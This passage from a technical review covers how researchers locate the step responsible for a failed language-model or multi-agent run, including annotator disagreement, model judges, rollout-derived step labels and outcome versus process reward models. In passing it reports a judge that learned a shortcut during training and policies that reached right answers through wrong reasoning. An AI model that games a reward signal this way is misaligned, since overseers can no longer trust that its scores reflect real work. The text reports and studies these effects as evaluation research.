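Zhang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Wang, Xie and Huo all settle disagreements about which step to blame by discussion, and publish one step per run. This makes sense if people disagree mostly because someone has overlooked something. But In and colleagues argue that experts can reasonably blame different steps because they have different ideas of what a correct run would have looked like. In their example, two analysts blame different steps for the same failure because one expects the agents to begin with a web search and the other would accept starting with code.

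Missing evidence explains some of the disagreement. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the full prompt and history it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably diagnose at least 21% of its runs from these logs. When the team reran one ambiguous case and recorded the inputs, most of the ambiguity disappeared.

Wang, Xie and Huo tested their consensus labels by replay. For each of 30 randomly chosen runs, the annotators wrote a corrected version of the marked step without looking at the reference fix, and the agent continued from there. All 30 runs succeeded, so correcting the marked step is very likely enough in at least 90% of such runs.

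As Wang, Xie and Huo acknowledge, this does not prove that the marked step was the only cause. A coding agent may misdiagnose a bug at step 10 and make a bad edit at step 30 because of it. Correcting either step could save the run, so In and colleagues could accept all 30 results without changing their view. Replaying the step that the overruled annotator had chosen would have tested the dispute better. The study also did not measure how often the agents would have succeeded if resumed from the same points without a correction.

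The 30 successes may not carry over to other kinds of runs either. Chen and colleagues report that many failures come from the design of the agent system and that correcting a step may not make a long run succeed. In their own replays, they therefore check only whether the next three steps improve.

Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model, Anthropic's Claude, re-annotate 88 of the runs labeled in Who&When. Claude read each run in full, without using the human labels, and recorded the earliest fault that led to the failure. It chose the same step as the human label in 40 runs, an earlier step in 37 (by a median of three steps) and a later step in 11. Where it chose an earlier step, a plan or list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the step marked by the human label acted on it.

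The human labels are not necessarily wrong in the 37 cases where the model chose an earlier step. The human label marks the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, while the model looked for the step where the error began. But Who&When's definition selects the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the failure, so if correcting the faulty plan would also have prevented it, the human label is too late. Wang, Wen and colleagues did not rerun the agents to check this.

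The 11 later steps are stronger evidence against the human labels. The researchers checked these cases by hand and found that in most of them the marked step was a real mistake that the agents later repaired, while a different fault caused the failure. If they are right, these labels are wrong under Who&When's own definition, even after three rounds of checking and discussion.

In 34 of the 95 failed runs it annotated across two datasets, Claude also found a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure. That supports In and colleagues, since two independent faults give an annotator two defensible choices. However, these annotations all come from one model, which may simply tend to blame early steps, and the researchers did not measure its agreement with human annotators using the same protocol.

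Their text search of all 184 logs, which does not depend on the annotator, showed that in 26 of the 58 long runs, the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the orchestrator and ended the run early. In 25 of these runs, the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25. Those agents may well have made serious mistakes, but nobody can tell from the logs whether the runs would have recovered had they continued.

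Better logs and a check for crashes would therefore remove some of the disagreement, but disagreement would remain over runs with two independent faults and runs where correcting either the plan or the resulting action would have prevented the failure.

### How well models find the step

Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to find the decisive step in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time until it saw a mistake, and repeatedly choosing the half of the log it thought contained the mistake. The step-by-step method found the exact step most often, 14.2% of the time, averaged over short and long runs and over tests where the model was and wasn't given the correct answer to the task. Random guessing would score 11.6% on the same basis. The model was much better at naming the responsible agent, which it did 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once.

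Newer models do considerably better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (October 2026), Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on part of Who&When. The models found the labelled step in 43% to 52% of the short runs and 25% to 39% of the long ones, where GPT-4o had found it in at most 9%. The percentages for the long runs are consistent with a test set of only 28, in which case the newer models differ by a few runs.

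Zheng, Wu and colleagues also tested whether small open models contain information about the failing step that is missing from their answers. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to pick out the labelled step. On short runs, Qwen 2.5 7B found the step at most 14% of the time when prompted, while a probe on its activations found it 48% of the time. They conclude that the model has the information but does not express it.

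Because the probes train on human labels, they may simply have learned where in a run annotators tend to place the mistake. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies label position as the main confound in this kind of test and reports accuracy as a gain over guessing from position alone.

Models also do better when they are given more of the information the agents had. With GPT-4o as the judge, Chen and colleagues let the model look up individual steps in the log, and it found the labelled step in 30.3% of their runs. When they removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, accuracy fell to 17%. When they let the model check its guesses by rerunning the agents, accuracy rose to 33.3%. In the Magentic-One runs, accuracy was 52% for mistakes in the last third of the run and 8% for those in the first third, probably because the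 effects of an early planning mistake can take many steps to appear.

Focusing the model's attention also helps. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports that a plain model judge found the step in 2% to 4% of runs and a more structured method in 28% to 31%. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), filtering out irrelevant parts of the log raised the best method's accuracy to 50.0%. On coding runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the step 24.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once and 52.0% of the time with Wang, Xie and Huo's system, which first has the model study the failing test and hides most tool output until the model requests it. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 55.9% with the same system.

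Giving the judge a correct answer usually helps, as it did for the physics solutions. But Wang, Xie and Huo's system did slightly worse, at 49.0%, when it also received a reference fix. They suggest that the fix led the model to focus more on the code edits and less on earlier mistakes in planning or exploration.

The best score on AgentProcessBench is 65.8%, from Gemini 3 Flash, but that benchmark is easier in one respect because it includes successful runs, and a judge gets credit for recognising that a run contains no errors. Fan and colleagues found that judges graded steps as correct too often and had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often graded as correct.

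In and colleagues argue that the low scores on Who&When come from accepting only one right answer. They asked each model three times which step was to blame, ranked the steps by how often the model blamed them, and scored the ranking's agreement with the experts' ranking from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the long runs, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking, and 0.79 on the short ones, compared with 0.31. The single-label format probably hides some reasonable answers, but it does not explain all of the earlier low scores, because In and colleagues tested newer models than GPT-4o, and newer models also do better on Who&When's single labels.

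Disagreement among annotators also makes the scores hard to interpret. If two experts blame the same step in only 40% to 50% of long runs, a judge that matches one expert's label 40% of the time may be about as good as a second expert.

### Training on disputed labels

Suppose three experts read a failed run of 20 steps, and two mark step 4 as the decisive one while the third marks step 15. A majority vote would label step 4 as wrong and treat step 15 like any unmarked step. A label set keeps both answers, although it does not record that step 4 had more support. *RecordRoute* (2026) uses sets to score predictions, so naming either step would count as correct. Sets can also be used in training. If a model assigns each step a probability of being the decisive one, the trainer can minimise −log(p₄ + p₁₅), which rewards the model for putting probability on either step.

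A soft label does record it. Each step gets the share of experts who marked it, here 2/3 for step 4, 1/3 for step 15 and 0 for the rest. In and colleagues calculate these shares to rank steps for evaluation, but a trainer could also use them as targets. For a model that gives each step a probability p of being faulty, the usual loss with a soft label q is

−[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

and it is lowest when p = q. Training on one randomly chosen expert's label for each run has the same optimum on average, so soft labels mainly reduce the number of runs needed. They do not correct a bias that the experts share. If all three tend to mark the action and overlook the faulty plan behind it, as the re-annotation suggests for some Who&When runs, the model will learn to do the same.

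Tolerance windows count a prediction as correct if it is close enough to the label. When Zhang and colleagues accepted any step within five of the label, the accuracy of reading the whole log at once rose from about 4% to 43% on long runs. They did not apply windows to the short runs, because a window that size would cover most of a ten-step log. Windows also poorly reflect how experts disagree, since only 16.8% of the mismatched pairs in *LongRCA Bench* were within five steps of each other. In the example, a window of two steps around step 4 would penalise steps 2, 3, 5 and 6, which no expert faulted, and would still miss step 15.

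Confidence weights reduce the influence of doubtful labels by multiplying each label's loss by a number between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues' annotators recorded which labels they doubted, so a trainer could give those 15% to 30% of labels a lower weight. This takes almost no extra work if the annotators note their doubts before discussion and the researchers keep the notes, but it does not help when annotators are confident in a wrong label.

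When a wrong penalty would do more harm than a missing one, a trainer can approve the steps before the earliest one that any expert marked, penalise only the steps that all the experts marked, and leave the rest unlabelled. In MP-Bench, this rule would keep only 16.2% of the marked steps as negative examples. It also takes more labelling time, because several experts must read each run. MP-Bench took 346 expert-hours for 289 runs, about 72 minutes per run, compared with 27 minutes for Who&When.

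A model can still learn from imperfect step labels. Fan and colleagues trained a judge on 800 of their annotated runs, rewarding it for matching the human grades, and its accuracy on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. This shows that the judge learned to grade as the annotators did, including any habits they shared.

Because step labels are expensive and ambiguous, some researchers train models to find the failing step without them. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) uses failed runs with no step labels. Yeh and colleagues instead trained a small network on 100 successful runs to learn what normal progress looks like and flag the steps of a failed run that depart from it. They report that, on a measure that combines missed steps and false alarms, the network was better than prompted models such as GPT-5 at finding steps that contributed to failure, by 20%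 on the kind of task it had trained on and by 7% on Who&When.

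## Deriving step labels from checks of the final result

The usual way to compute step labels without annotators is to stop an attempt partway, have a model finish it several times, and count how many of the endings are correct. The count estimates the value of the partial attempt, which is the probability that a given policy will succeed from that point:

V(s₁…sₜ) = P(success | the policy continues from steps s₁…sₜ)

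The advantage of step t is the difference the step makes to that probability:

A(sₜ) = V(s₁…sₜ) − V(s₁…sₜ₋₁)

In the fraction solution from the first section, the value was 0.9 after step 3 and 0.1 after the mistake in step 4, so the advantage of step 4 was −0.8. For an agent, the probability also accounts for chance events outside the model, such as what a search engine returns.

### Rollout labels for written solutions

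*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer and measures it with rollouts. Two small models each wrote 15 solutions to every GSM8K and MATH training problem. Another model, the completer, then continued each solution eight times from the end of every step, and a program compared the eight answers with the key. These checks produced step labels for about 170,000 GSM8K solutions and 270,000 MATH solutions.

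The rollout counts were turned into two kinds of step label. A hard label is 1 if at least one rollout reaches the correct answer and 0 if none does. A soft label is the fraction of rollouts that succeed, so three successes out of eight give 0.375.

After step 1 of the fraction solution, where the value is 0.8, six or seven of the eight rollouts will typically succeed, and the hard label is almost certainly 1. After the mistake in step 4, where the value is 0.1, all eight rollouts fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. In the other 57% of cases, at least one rollout recovers, and the hard label is 1 even though the step is wrong. The soft label will usually be 0 or 1/8, which is close to the true value of 0.1.

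To check their labels, Wang, Li and colleagues marked 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four rollouts per step, the hard labels matched the human ones 86% of the time. Agreement fell with more rollouts, which the researchers attribute to false positives. In the fraction example, for instance, the chance that at least one rollout recovers from step 4 rises from 34% with four rollouts to 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels as rollouts increased. The sample is small, and a completer can usually finish a sound partial solution to a grade-school problem, so agreement is probably lower on harder material.

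### Errors from too few rollouts

Rollouts can also give a correct step a negative label. Suppose a step is correct but the rest of the problem is difficult, and the policy succeeds from there only 25% of the time. All eight rollouts then fail with probability 0.75⁸, or about 10%, in which case the step gets a hard label of 0. If a solution has five such steps, the chance that at least one gets a 0 is 41%.

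| Chance of success from this point | No success in 4 rollouts | No success in 8 rollouts | No success in 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 10% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 25% | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 6% | 0.4% | below 0.01% |

These percentages are the chances that a step gets a 0 because none of its rollouts succeed. That label is an error for a correct step but accurate for a wrong one. Using more rollouts therefore gives fewer correct steps a 0, but also fewer wrong steps, and no number of rollouts removes both errors.

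Soft labels avoid the all-or-nothing cut-off, but they are noisy. If the true value is 0.25, the estimate from eight rollouts has a standard deviation of 0.15. Advantage estimates are noisier because each is the difference between two value estimates. Step 2 of the fraction solution raises the value from 0.8 to 0.9, but with eight rollouts before the step and eight after it, the estimated advantage of 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.18. Reducing that to 0.05 would take about 100 rollouts at each point.

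A trainer can also change the policy that writes the continuations. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, use a policy that samples five continuations and keeps the best. This policy fails only if all five fail, so a value of p becomes 1 − (1 − p)⁵. One of their reasons is that estimates become less noisy as values approach 1. The estimate does become less noisy for the correct first step of the fraction solution, whose value rises from 0.8 to 0.9997. But the value after the mistake in step 4 rises from 0.1 to 0.41, close to 0.5, where estimates are noisiest. Each trial also takes five continuations instead of one.

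Other researchers accept the noise and try to limit its effect. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), by Luo, Liu and colleagues, leaves out problems that are too easy or too hard for the model. *SCAN* (2025) uses a confidence score to measure how the noise is distributed, then trains in a way that tolerates it.

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether soft or hard labels train a better model. Wang, Li and colleagues found no substantial difference. Luo and colleagues found that a model trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of test steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for hard labels. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found little difference on raw rollout data, but hard labels did much better once the team had filtered out doubtful labels.

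### The cost of labelling a 20-step attempt

In a 20-step solution, a completer can take over after each of the first 19 steps, and the answer check already covers the last one. Running eight rollouts from each of these points gives 152 rollouts with an average of ten steps left to write, so the completer writes about 1,520 steps to label 20.

Luo and colleagues reduce the number of rollouts by using a binary search to find the first wrong step. Their program cuts a failed solution in the middle and samples eight rollouts from there. If any succeeds, it assumes that the first half is sound and searches the second half; otherwise, it searches the first half. In their illustration, 25% of the rollouts succeed after step 4, 50% after step 6 and none after step 7, so three cuts identify step 7 as the first error. A 20-step solution needs at most five cuts, or 40 rollouts.

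The search depends on judging every cut correctly. If the true chance of success after step 4 were 25%, all eight rollouts would fail about one time in ten, and the search would then blame one of the first four steps without ever checking step 7. Conversely, if a rollout recovers from an error by luck, the search moves past the real error. Running rollouts at every step would at least let a trainer notice when step 4 looked hopeless but step 6 looked promising.

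The full algorithm, OmegaPRM, also saves every rollout and searches the failed ones as new solutions. It favours failures that started from a point where most rollouts succeed, because the policy should have been able to avoid those mistakes. With the same computing budget, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels, while running rollouts at every step produced 200,000.

The binary search runs no rollouts from the steps after the first error, and researchers differ in how they handle these steps. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes marking them all as incorrect. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues remove them from the training data, much as PRM800K's annotators left such steps unlabelled.

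### Unlikely to recover, or wrong

A low rollout label means that the policy used for the rollouts rarely reaches the right answer from that step, not that the step is wrong. Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the first hundred square numbers, and the model writes "add them one at a time". The plan is valid, but a policy that often makes arithmetic slips will almost never finish it correctly, so the step will get a 0.

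A wrong step can also get a high value. In the other attempt at the fraction, a sign error led to x = −14, which the model then changed to 14. If the policy usually makes that change, most rollouts will succeed and the sign error will look harmless. The same happens when the completer has memorised the answer and gives it regardless of the earlier steps. Wang, Li and colleagues found that their labels were clearly worse when the completer had not been trained on the questions, and they suggest training completers on them in advance. This probably helps a completer finish sound solutions, but it could also hide wrong steps.

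Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, describe this as the difference between judging whether a step is correct and predicting future success. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on three kinds of step label and scored it on ProcessBench. Labels made with rollouts on 860,000 solutions gave 40.1. Labels from a language-model judge on the same solutions gave 46.5, and human labels from PRM800K gave 56.5 with less than a third as many examples.

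The gap between the model trained on rollout labels and the one trained on human labels depends on problem difficulty. On grade-school problems, the rollout-label model did better, scoring 74.0 against 68.2. On Omni-MATH, the harder of the two olympiad sets, it scored 19.8 against 44.3. On the other olympiad set, it passed only 41.3% of the sound solutions, while the human-label model passed 87.3%. This would be expected if many correct steps on hard problems had been labeled 0. But a model trained on the original Math-Shepherd labels had the opposite fault, passing 93.8% of the sound olympiad solutions and locating only 7.4% of the errors. The bias therefore depends on how the rollouts are run.

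The team also trained a model on only the solutions for which the rollouts and the language-model judge put the error in the same place. These made up about 40% of the data, so the two methods disagreed on most solutions. The resulting model did about as well on ProcessBench as the one trained on all of the judge's labels.

Some researchers train on both kinds of label. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, give one model two outputs, one for whether a step is correct and one for the chance of eventual success. When they first compared separate models for the two tasks, the correctness model was better at detecting errors early in a solution, and the success model was better later. This makes sense, since a policy with only two steps left has little chance to repair an old mistake or make a new one.

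The chance of success is the more useful score for choosing which of several partial solutions to continue, because the solver has to finish with the policy it has. It can also help train a policy. Setlur and colleagues look for the "first pit" of a failed solution, in practice the earliest step with the lowest estimated value, and use it to build preference pairs.

### Replaying and sabotaging agent runs

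Rollouts are much harder to use with agents. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents take actions a trainer cannot undo and retry, such as sending emails and deleting files. Even in a simulated environment that allows restarts, running eight rollouts after every turn of a 50-turn run would take about 9,800 turns to label 50 turns.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, label steps by testing corrections. They collected runs from six multi-agent systems on coding, mathematics and general-assistant tasks. For each failed run, the language model DeepSeek-R1 reads the log, any error messages and the correct solution. It then makes a small correction to one action at a time, starting from the first step, and the agents continue from each correction. The first step whose correction leads to success is labeled the decisive step,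 as defined for Who&When.

A second method creates failures from successful runs. It corrupts the action at a random step and lets the agents continue. If the run then fails, the corrupted step becomes the label. Together, the two methods produced more than 2,000 labelled failures.

Both procedures can mislabel steps because agents behave differently each time they run. Suppose that a system has a 20% chance of succeeding when it restarts from any early step, whether or not the correction helps. If the real mistake is at step 6, there is a 67% chance that at least one of the first five replays succeeds by luck, so that an earlier step is wrongly labeled as the mistake. Replaying the original action as well would show how often this happens, but the procedure doesn't do this. Giving DeepSeek-R1 the correct solution is another risk. It is told not to reveal the solution, but even a hint at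 step 1 could rescue a run whose mistake came much later. Sabotaged runs avoid the risk of such hints, although artificial mistakes may be easier to spot than natural ones.

Training on the labels made a small model, Qwen3-8B, better at finding the labelled step in Who&When runs. It found the step in 1.7% to 3.5% of the long runs before training and 20.7% after. On the short runs, it found the step in 4.0% to 5.6% before training and 37.3% to 42.9% after, depending on whether it saw the correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, found the step in 17.2% to 19.0% of the 58 long runs, only one or two runs fewer than the trained Qwen3-8B. General-purpose models from 2026 do better than both on the long runs.

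### Step scores from a policy and its reference model

Oh and colleagues avoid rollouts altogether by comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning. Many reinforcement-learning methods reward a policy for success but penalise it for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this training. Let β be the strength of the penalty and Q(s, a) the expected later reward, after penalties, of taking action a in situation s. The best policy under this objective is

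π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The value of the situation is V(s) = β log Z(s). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

β log [π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the advantage of the action. It is positive if training raised the action's probability, say from 0.2 to 0.4, and negative if training lowered it, say from 0.2 to 0.05. Oh and colleagues call this the progress advantage. They prove that the equation still holds when the environment responds at random, as it does for agents. Computing the progress advantage takes only the probabilities that the two models give to each token, which the researchers combine into a score for each step.

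The proof assumes that training found the best possible policy, which the researchers admit is almost impossible to check for a released model. The advantage is also defined by the developer's reward, which may have included much more than checks of final results. Developers rarely publish the exact reference model, so the researchers usually substitute the base model from before any fine-tuning.

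In a small experiment on this substitution, a model trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, attempted each of 64 puzzles 128 times. With the true reference model, the score picked a successful attempt for every puzzle. With the base model instead, it did only 4.1 percentage points better than a random pick. On FrozenLake, a game in which moves sometimes go wrong by chance, the score did much worse than a perfect picker even with the true reference.

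On more realistic agent tasks, the researchers used the score to choose one of eight runs. Averaged over four benchmarks, the chosen runs succeeded 38.8% of the time for Gemma4-4B, compared with 33.1% for an average run. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 62.1% and 54.7%. Most of the gain came from online shopping and airline customer service. On the other two benchmarks, choosing runs by score did no better than having the model always take its most likely next token. The researchers also picked the way of combining token scores that worked best for each task, which makes the results look better than they otherwise would. They report that a single fixed method still beat the alternatives.

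The team also tested the score on Who&When by blaming the lowest-scoring step. On the long runs, it came close to AgenTracer, a model trained for this task, although the score needed no such training. But AgenTracer found about one labelled step in five, so the score still blamed the wrong step most of the time.

### Judges rewarded only for their final verdict

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, train a judge to find wrong steps without giving it any step labels. In their method, TIPS, the judge is a language model that reads an attempt, reasons about it in writing, then marks each step as right or wrong and gives a verdict on the whole attempt. The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the outcome label and 0 otherwise, and the step marks do not affect it.

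For each attempt, the model writes several such judgements. Training makes every token more likely in judgements that did better than the group's average and less likely in those that did worse. If checking the steps carefully leads to more correct verdicts, training will reinforce it, and the step marks should improve.

Training used only 3,200 attempts with outcome labels. On ProcessBench, it raised the score of the 4-billion-parameter thinking version of Qwen3, which reasons at length before answering, from 60.3 to 85.2, and that of the standard version from 63.8 to 77.7. Claude 4.7 Opus scored 79.3 without special training, and o1-mini, at 87.9, was the only model in the comparison that beat the trained thinking version. Two earlier methods that also learn step scores from outcome labels reached only 45.3 and 41.5, even with 197,000 attempts. When trained on *SCAN*'s rollout labels instead,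 the standard version scored 61.7, slightly below the 63.8 it scored without special training.

Nearly all of the improvement depended on written reasoning. When the standard model gave its marks and verdict without reasoning first, training raised its ProcessBench score by 0.7 points instead of 13.9. The outcome labels therefore seem to strengthen a skill the model already had, since 3,200 yes-or-no labels contain little information about algebra.

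Fan, Cong and colleagues support the method with an inequality about information, measured in bits:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

The left-hand side is how much information the written reasoning Z gives about the true step labels Y, beyond R, what the model had already worked out on reading the attempt. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the outcome D before the reasoning, the second depends on how often the verdict is wrong (Pₑ), and the third is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the step labels are known. Suppose that, given R, the attempt is equally likely to be right or wrong, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and that the model's final verdict is wrong 10% of the time, which subtracts 0.47 bits. If the step labels determine the outcome, as they nearly do in mathematics, the reasoning must add at least 0.53 bits of information about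 the step labels.

However, this does not guarantee that the judge can locate the error. The right-hand side of the inequality is at most 1 bit, and identifying one of ten equally likely steps takes about 3.3 bits. A judge that knew only that there was a mistake somewhere could satisfy the inequality, so the evidence that TIPS improves error location comes from the experiments.

In one of those experiments, the judge apparently learned a shortcut. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's verdicts improved quickly, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. A version of the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning kept improving on both measures. The researchers suggest stopping training when the verdicts stop improving and the written reasoning starts to get shorter. This rule requires no step labels.

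TIPS helped much less with agents. On AgentProcessBench, accuracy in finding the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1% for the 4-billion-parameter thinking model, from 41.5% to 46.0% for a larger one and from 42.5% to 45.0% for the standard one. The gains also varied by type of question. The larger model improved by 17.2 points on general-assistant questions but got 3.2 points worse on questions that require combining facts from several documents.

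Fan, Cong and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to a looser connection between steps and outcomes. To judge a mathematical answer, a model usually has to check the derivation, where it can find a wrong line. But an agent may fail without any clearly wrong step, because it never took a necessary action, gathered too little evidence or spent its turns on an unproductive search. This looser connection makes the third term of the inequality larger. If the step labels left half a bit of uncertainty about the outcome, the guaranteed 0.53 bits would shrink to 0.03.

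## Reward models trained on outcome labels and on step labels

A reward model scores a language model's work. Trainers usually build one by adapting a language model to output a probability instead of the next word. An outcome reward model is trained on outcome labels and scores whole attempts, while a process reward model is trained on step labels and scores each step. Both can be used to pick the best of several finished solutions or to supply rewards while a policy trains.

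### Targets and losses

A reward model can make one prediction at the end of a solution or one after every token. Cobbe and colleagues tried both for their verifier, using only outcome labels. In the token-by-token version, the target for every token is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This version learned more slowly at first but ended up more accurate, while the single-prediction version soon began to overfit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that predicting throughout a solution encourages the model to judge the reasoning rather than memorise the correct answers. Lightman and colleagues also trained their outcome reward model to predict after every token.

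The usual loss is binary cross-entropy, the same formula as for soft labels. For a prediction p, the loss is −log p when the target is 1 and −log(1 − p) when the target is 0.

A process reward model can use the same loss, but it predicts only after the last token of each step, with that step's label as the target. Steps after the first error have no label and add nothing to the loss. Some researchers, including Chen, He and colleagues, instead use the squared difference between prediction and target.

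The table shows both sets of targets for the failed fraction solution, which goes wrong at step 4. The predictions in the last column are invented.

| Step | Outcome target | Best outcome prediction | Step target | Process model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Denominator is 3x − 7 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 2. x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 3. 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 |
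| 4. 5x = 6x − 7 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 5. x = 7 | 0 | 0 | none | 0.60 |

The outcome target is 0 at every step of this attempt because 7 is the wrong answer. But 90% of all attempts that begin with the same three steps reach the correct answer, 14, and have a target of 1, so the average loss after step 3 is lowest when the model predicts 0.9. With enough attempts, an outcome reward model therefore learns the value of each partial solution, which is also what rollouts estimate. Chen, He and colleagues note that this uses data more efficiently than rollouts but gives less accurate estimates.

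A single failed attempt gives the outcome model a poor training signal, though. If the model already predicts 0.9 after step 3, its loss there is 2.30, about twenty times its loss after the wrong step 4 (0.11). Training on this attempt therefore lowers the score of a correct line the most, and only successful attempts that share the line raise it again. The process reward model's losses on the first four steps are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.22, so most of the correction applies to the wrong step.

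### Scoring solutions and choosing the best of N

Comparing solutions requires a single score for each. For an outcome reward model, Lightman and colleagues use the prediction at the final token. For a process reward model, they multiply the step probabilities to get the probability that every step is right. Others commonly use the lowest step probability. The faulty fraction solution scores 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.11 by the product and 0.20 by the minimum. Suppose a correct solution, with 5x = 6x − 14 and x = 14, gets step probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.96. Its product is 0.81 and its minimum is 0.93, so it scores higher than the faulty solution under either rule.

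The product and minimum rules can disagree when solutions differ in length. A solution with twenty correct steps scored 0.95 each has a product of 0.36. A five-step solution with one doubtful step at 0.40 and four steps at 0.99 has a product of 0.38, so it ranks slightly higher under the product rule. Under the minimum rule, the long solution ranks much higher, at 0.95 against 0.40. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge the product rule's bias against long solutions. In their tests, the share of problems solved ranged only from 77.4% to 78.2% across both rules, whether neutral steps were counted as right or wrong.

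Both rules assume that each score is the probability that a step is right, but scores learned from rollouts estimate eventual success. The correct solution might have values of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.98 and 1, whose product is 0.64 even though the answer is right. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that the last score worked much better than the product or minimum for models trained on rollout labels, and that the opposite was true for models trained on labels from people or a language-model judge.

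In best-of-N selection, a policy writes N solutions to a problem, x₁ to x_N, and a program submits the one that the reward model f scores highest:

i* = argmax f(xᵢ), for i = 1, …, N

Researchers report how often the answer a reward model chooses from N solutions is right, and often compare this with a majority vote, which submits the most common answer and needs no reward model. With any selection method, accuracy cannot exceed the share of problems for which at least one of the N answers is right. If a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, 100 solutions will include a right answer 63% of the time, but a majority vote will almost never pick it. Lightman and colleagues' process reward model found a valid solution to a trigonometry problem that their policy solved in only 0.1% of attempts.

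A larger N also gives the reward model more chances to make a mistake. In Cobbe and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose until N reached about 400 and then fell, probably because larger samples contain more wrong solutions that the reward model scores highly.

Uesato and colleagues combine scoring with voting by adding up the scores of all solutions that give the same answer and choosing the answer with the highest total. This can favor a wrong answer, since three solutions that end in 7 and score 0.3 each would beat one that ends in 14 and scores 0.8. The method still lowered their error by about one percentage point on average, though Lightman and colleagues saw no noticeable gain.

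### A near tie on grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues ran the first full comparison of outcome and process supervision, on the GSM8K problems. Their policy was a 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on human-written solutions. They trained the outcome reward model on 96 sampled solutions per training problem, each checked by a program. They trained the process reward model on only 1,560 solutions, in which people had marked the first major mistake. Because this set was so small, they started from the outcome reward model's weights. They then selected among 96 solutions for each test problem.

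| Selection method | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Both reward models helped a great deal, and by nearly the same amount. Annotators checked the reasoning behind 200 correct answers for each method, and the error rates were 4.4% for the outcome model and 3.5% for the process model, a difference of about two solutions. Depending on how the researchers counted disagreements between annotators, these rates ranged from 0.6% to 8.3% for the outcome model and from 0.5% to 6.5% for the process model.

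Accounts differ on which kind of supervision needed fewer labels. Lightman and colleagues write that step supervision reached a similar error with less data, which fits the 1,560 annotated solutions. However, the process model also built on what the outcome model had learned from several hundred thousand automatic labels. Uesato and colleagues themselves call outcome supervision the label-efficient choice, but they are comparing ways to train the policy, where a final answer takes one to four tokens per question and a written solution takes hundreds.

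The clearest difference in reasoning also came from training the policy. One policy learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer, and the other learned from human-written solutions. With majority voting, the first answered 23.5% of problems wrong and the second 22.3%. But 19.8% of the first policy's right answers came from solutions with a wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. One such solution, to a problem about how many face masks someone uses in two days, included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct total of 12. Selecting among the first policy's solutions with an outcome reward model lowered its rate of right answers with flawed solutions only to 12.4%.

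The outcome reward model also judged steps fairly well. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels it had trained on 77% of the time. The training targets could explain some of this difference. In a failed attempt, a good opening step has a step label of 1 and an outcome label of 0, and a model that has learned the value of that opening will predict a high number, which matches the step label. But the researchers found a similar pattern at the final step, where this explanation doesn't apply. They suspect that recognising correct steps is easier for the model than working out the answer itself. They also warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong reasoning seldom leads to a right answer.

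### A larger test on competition problems

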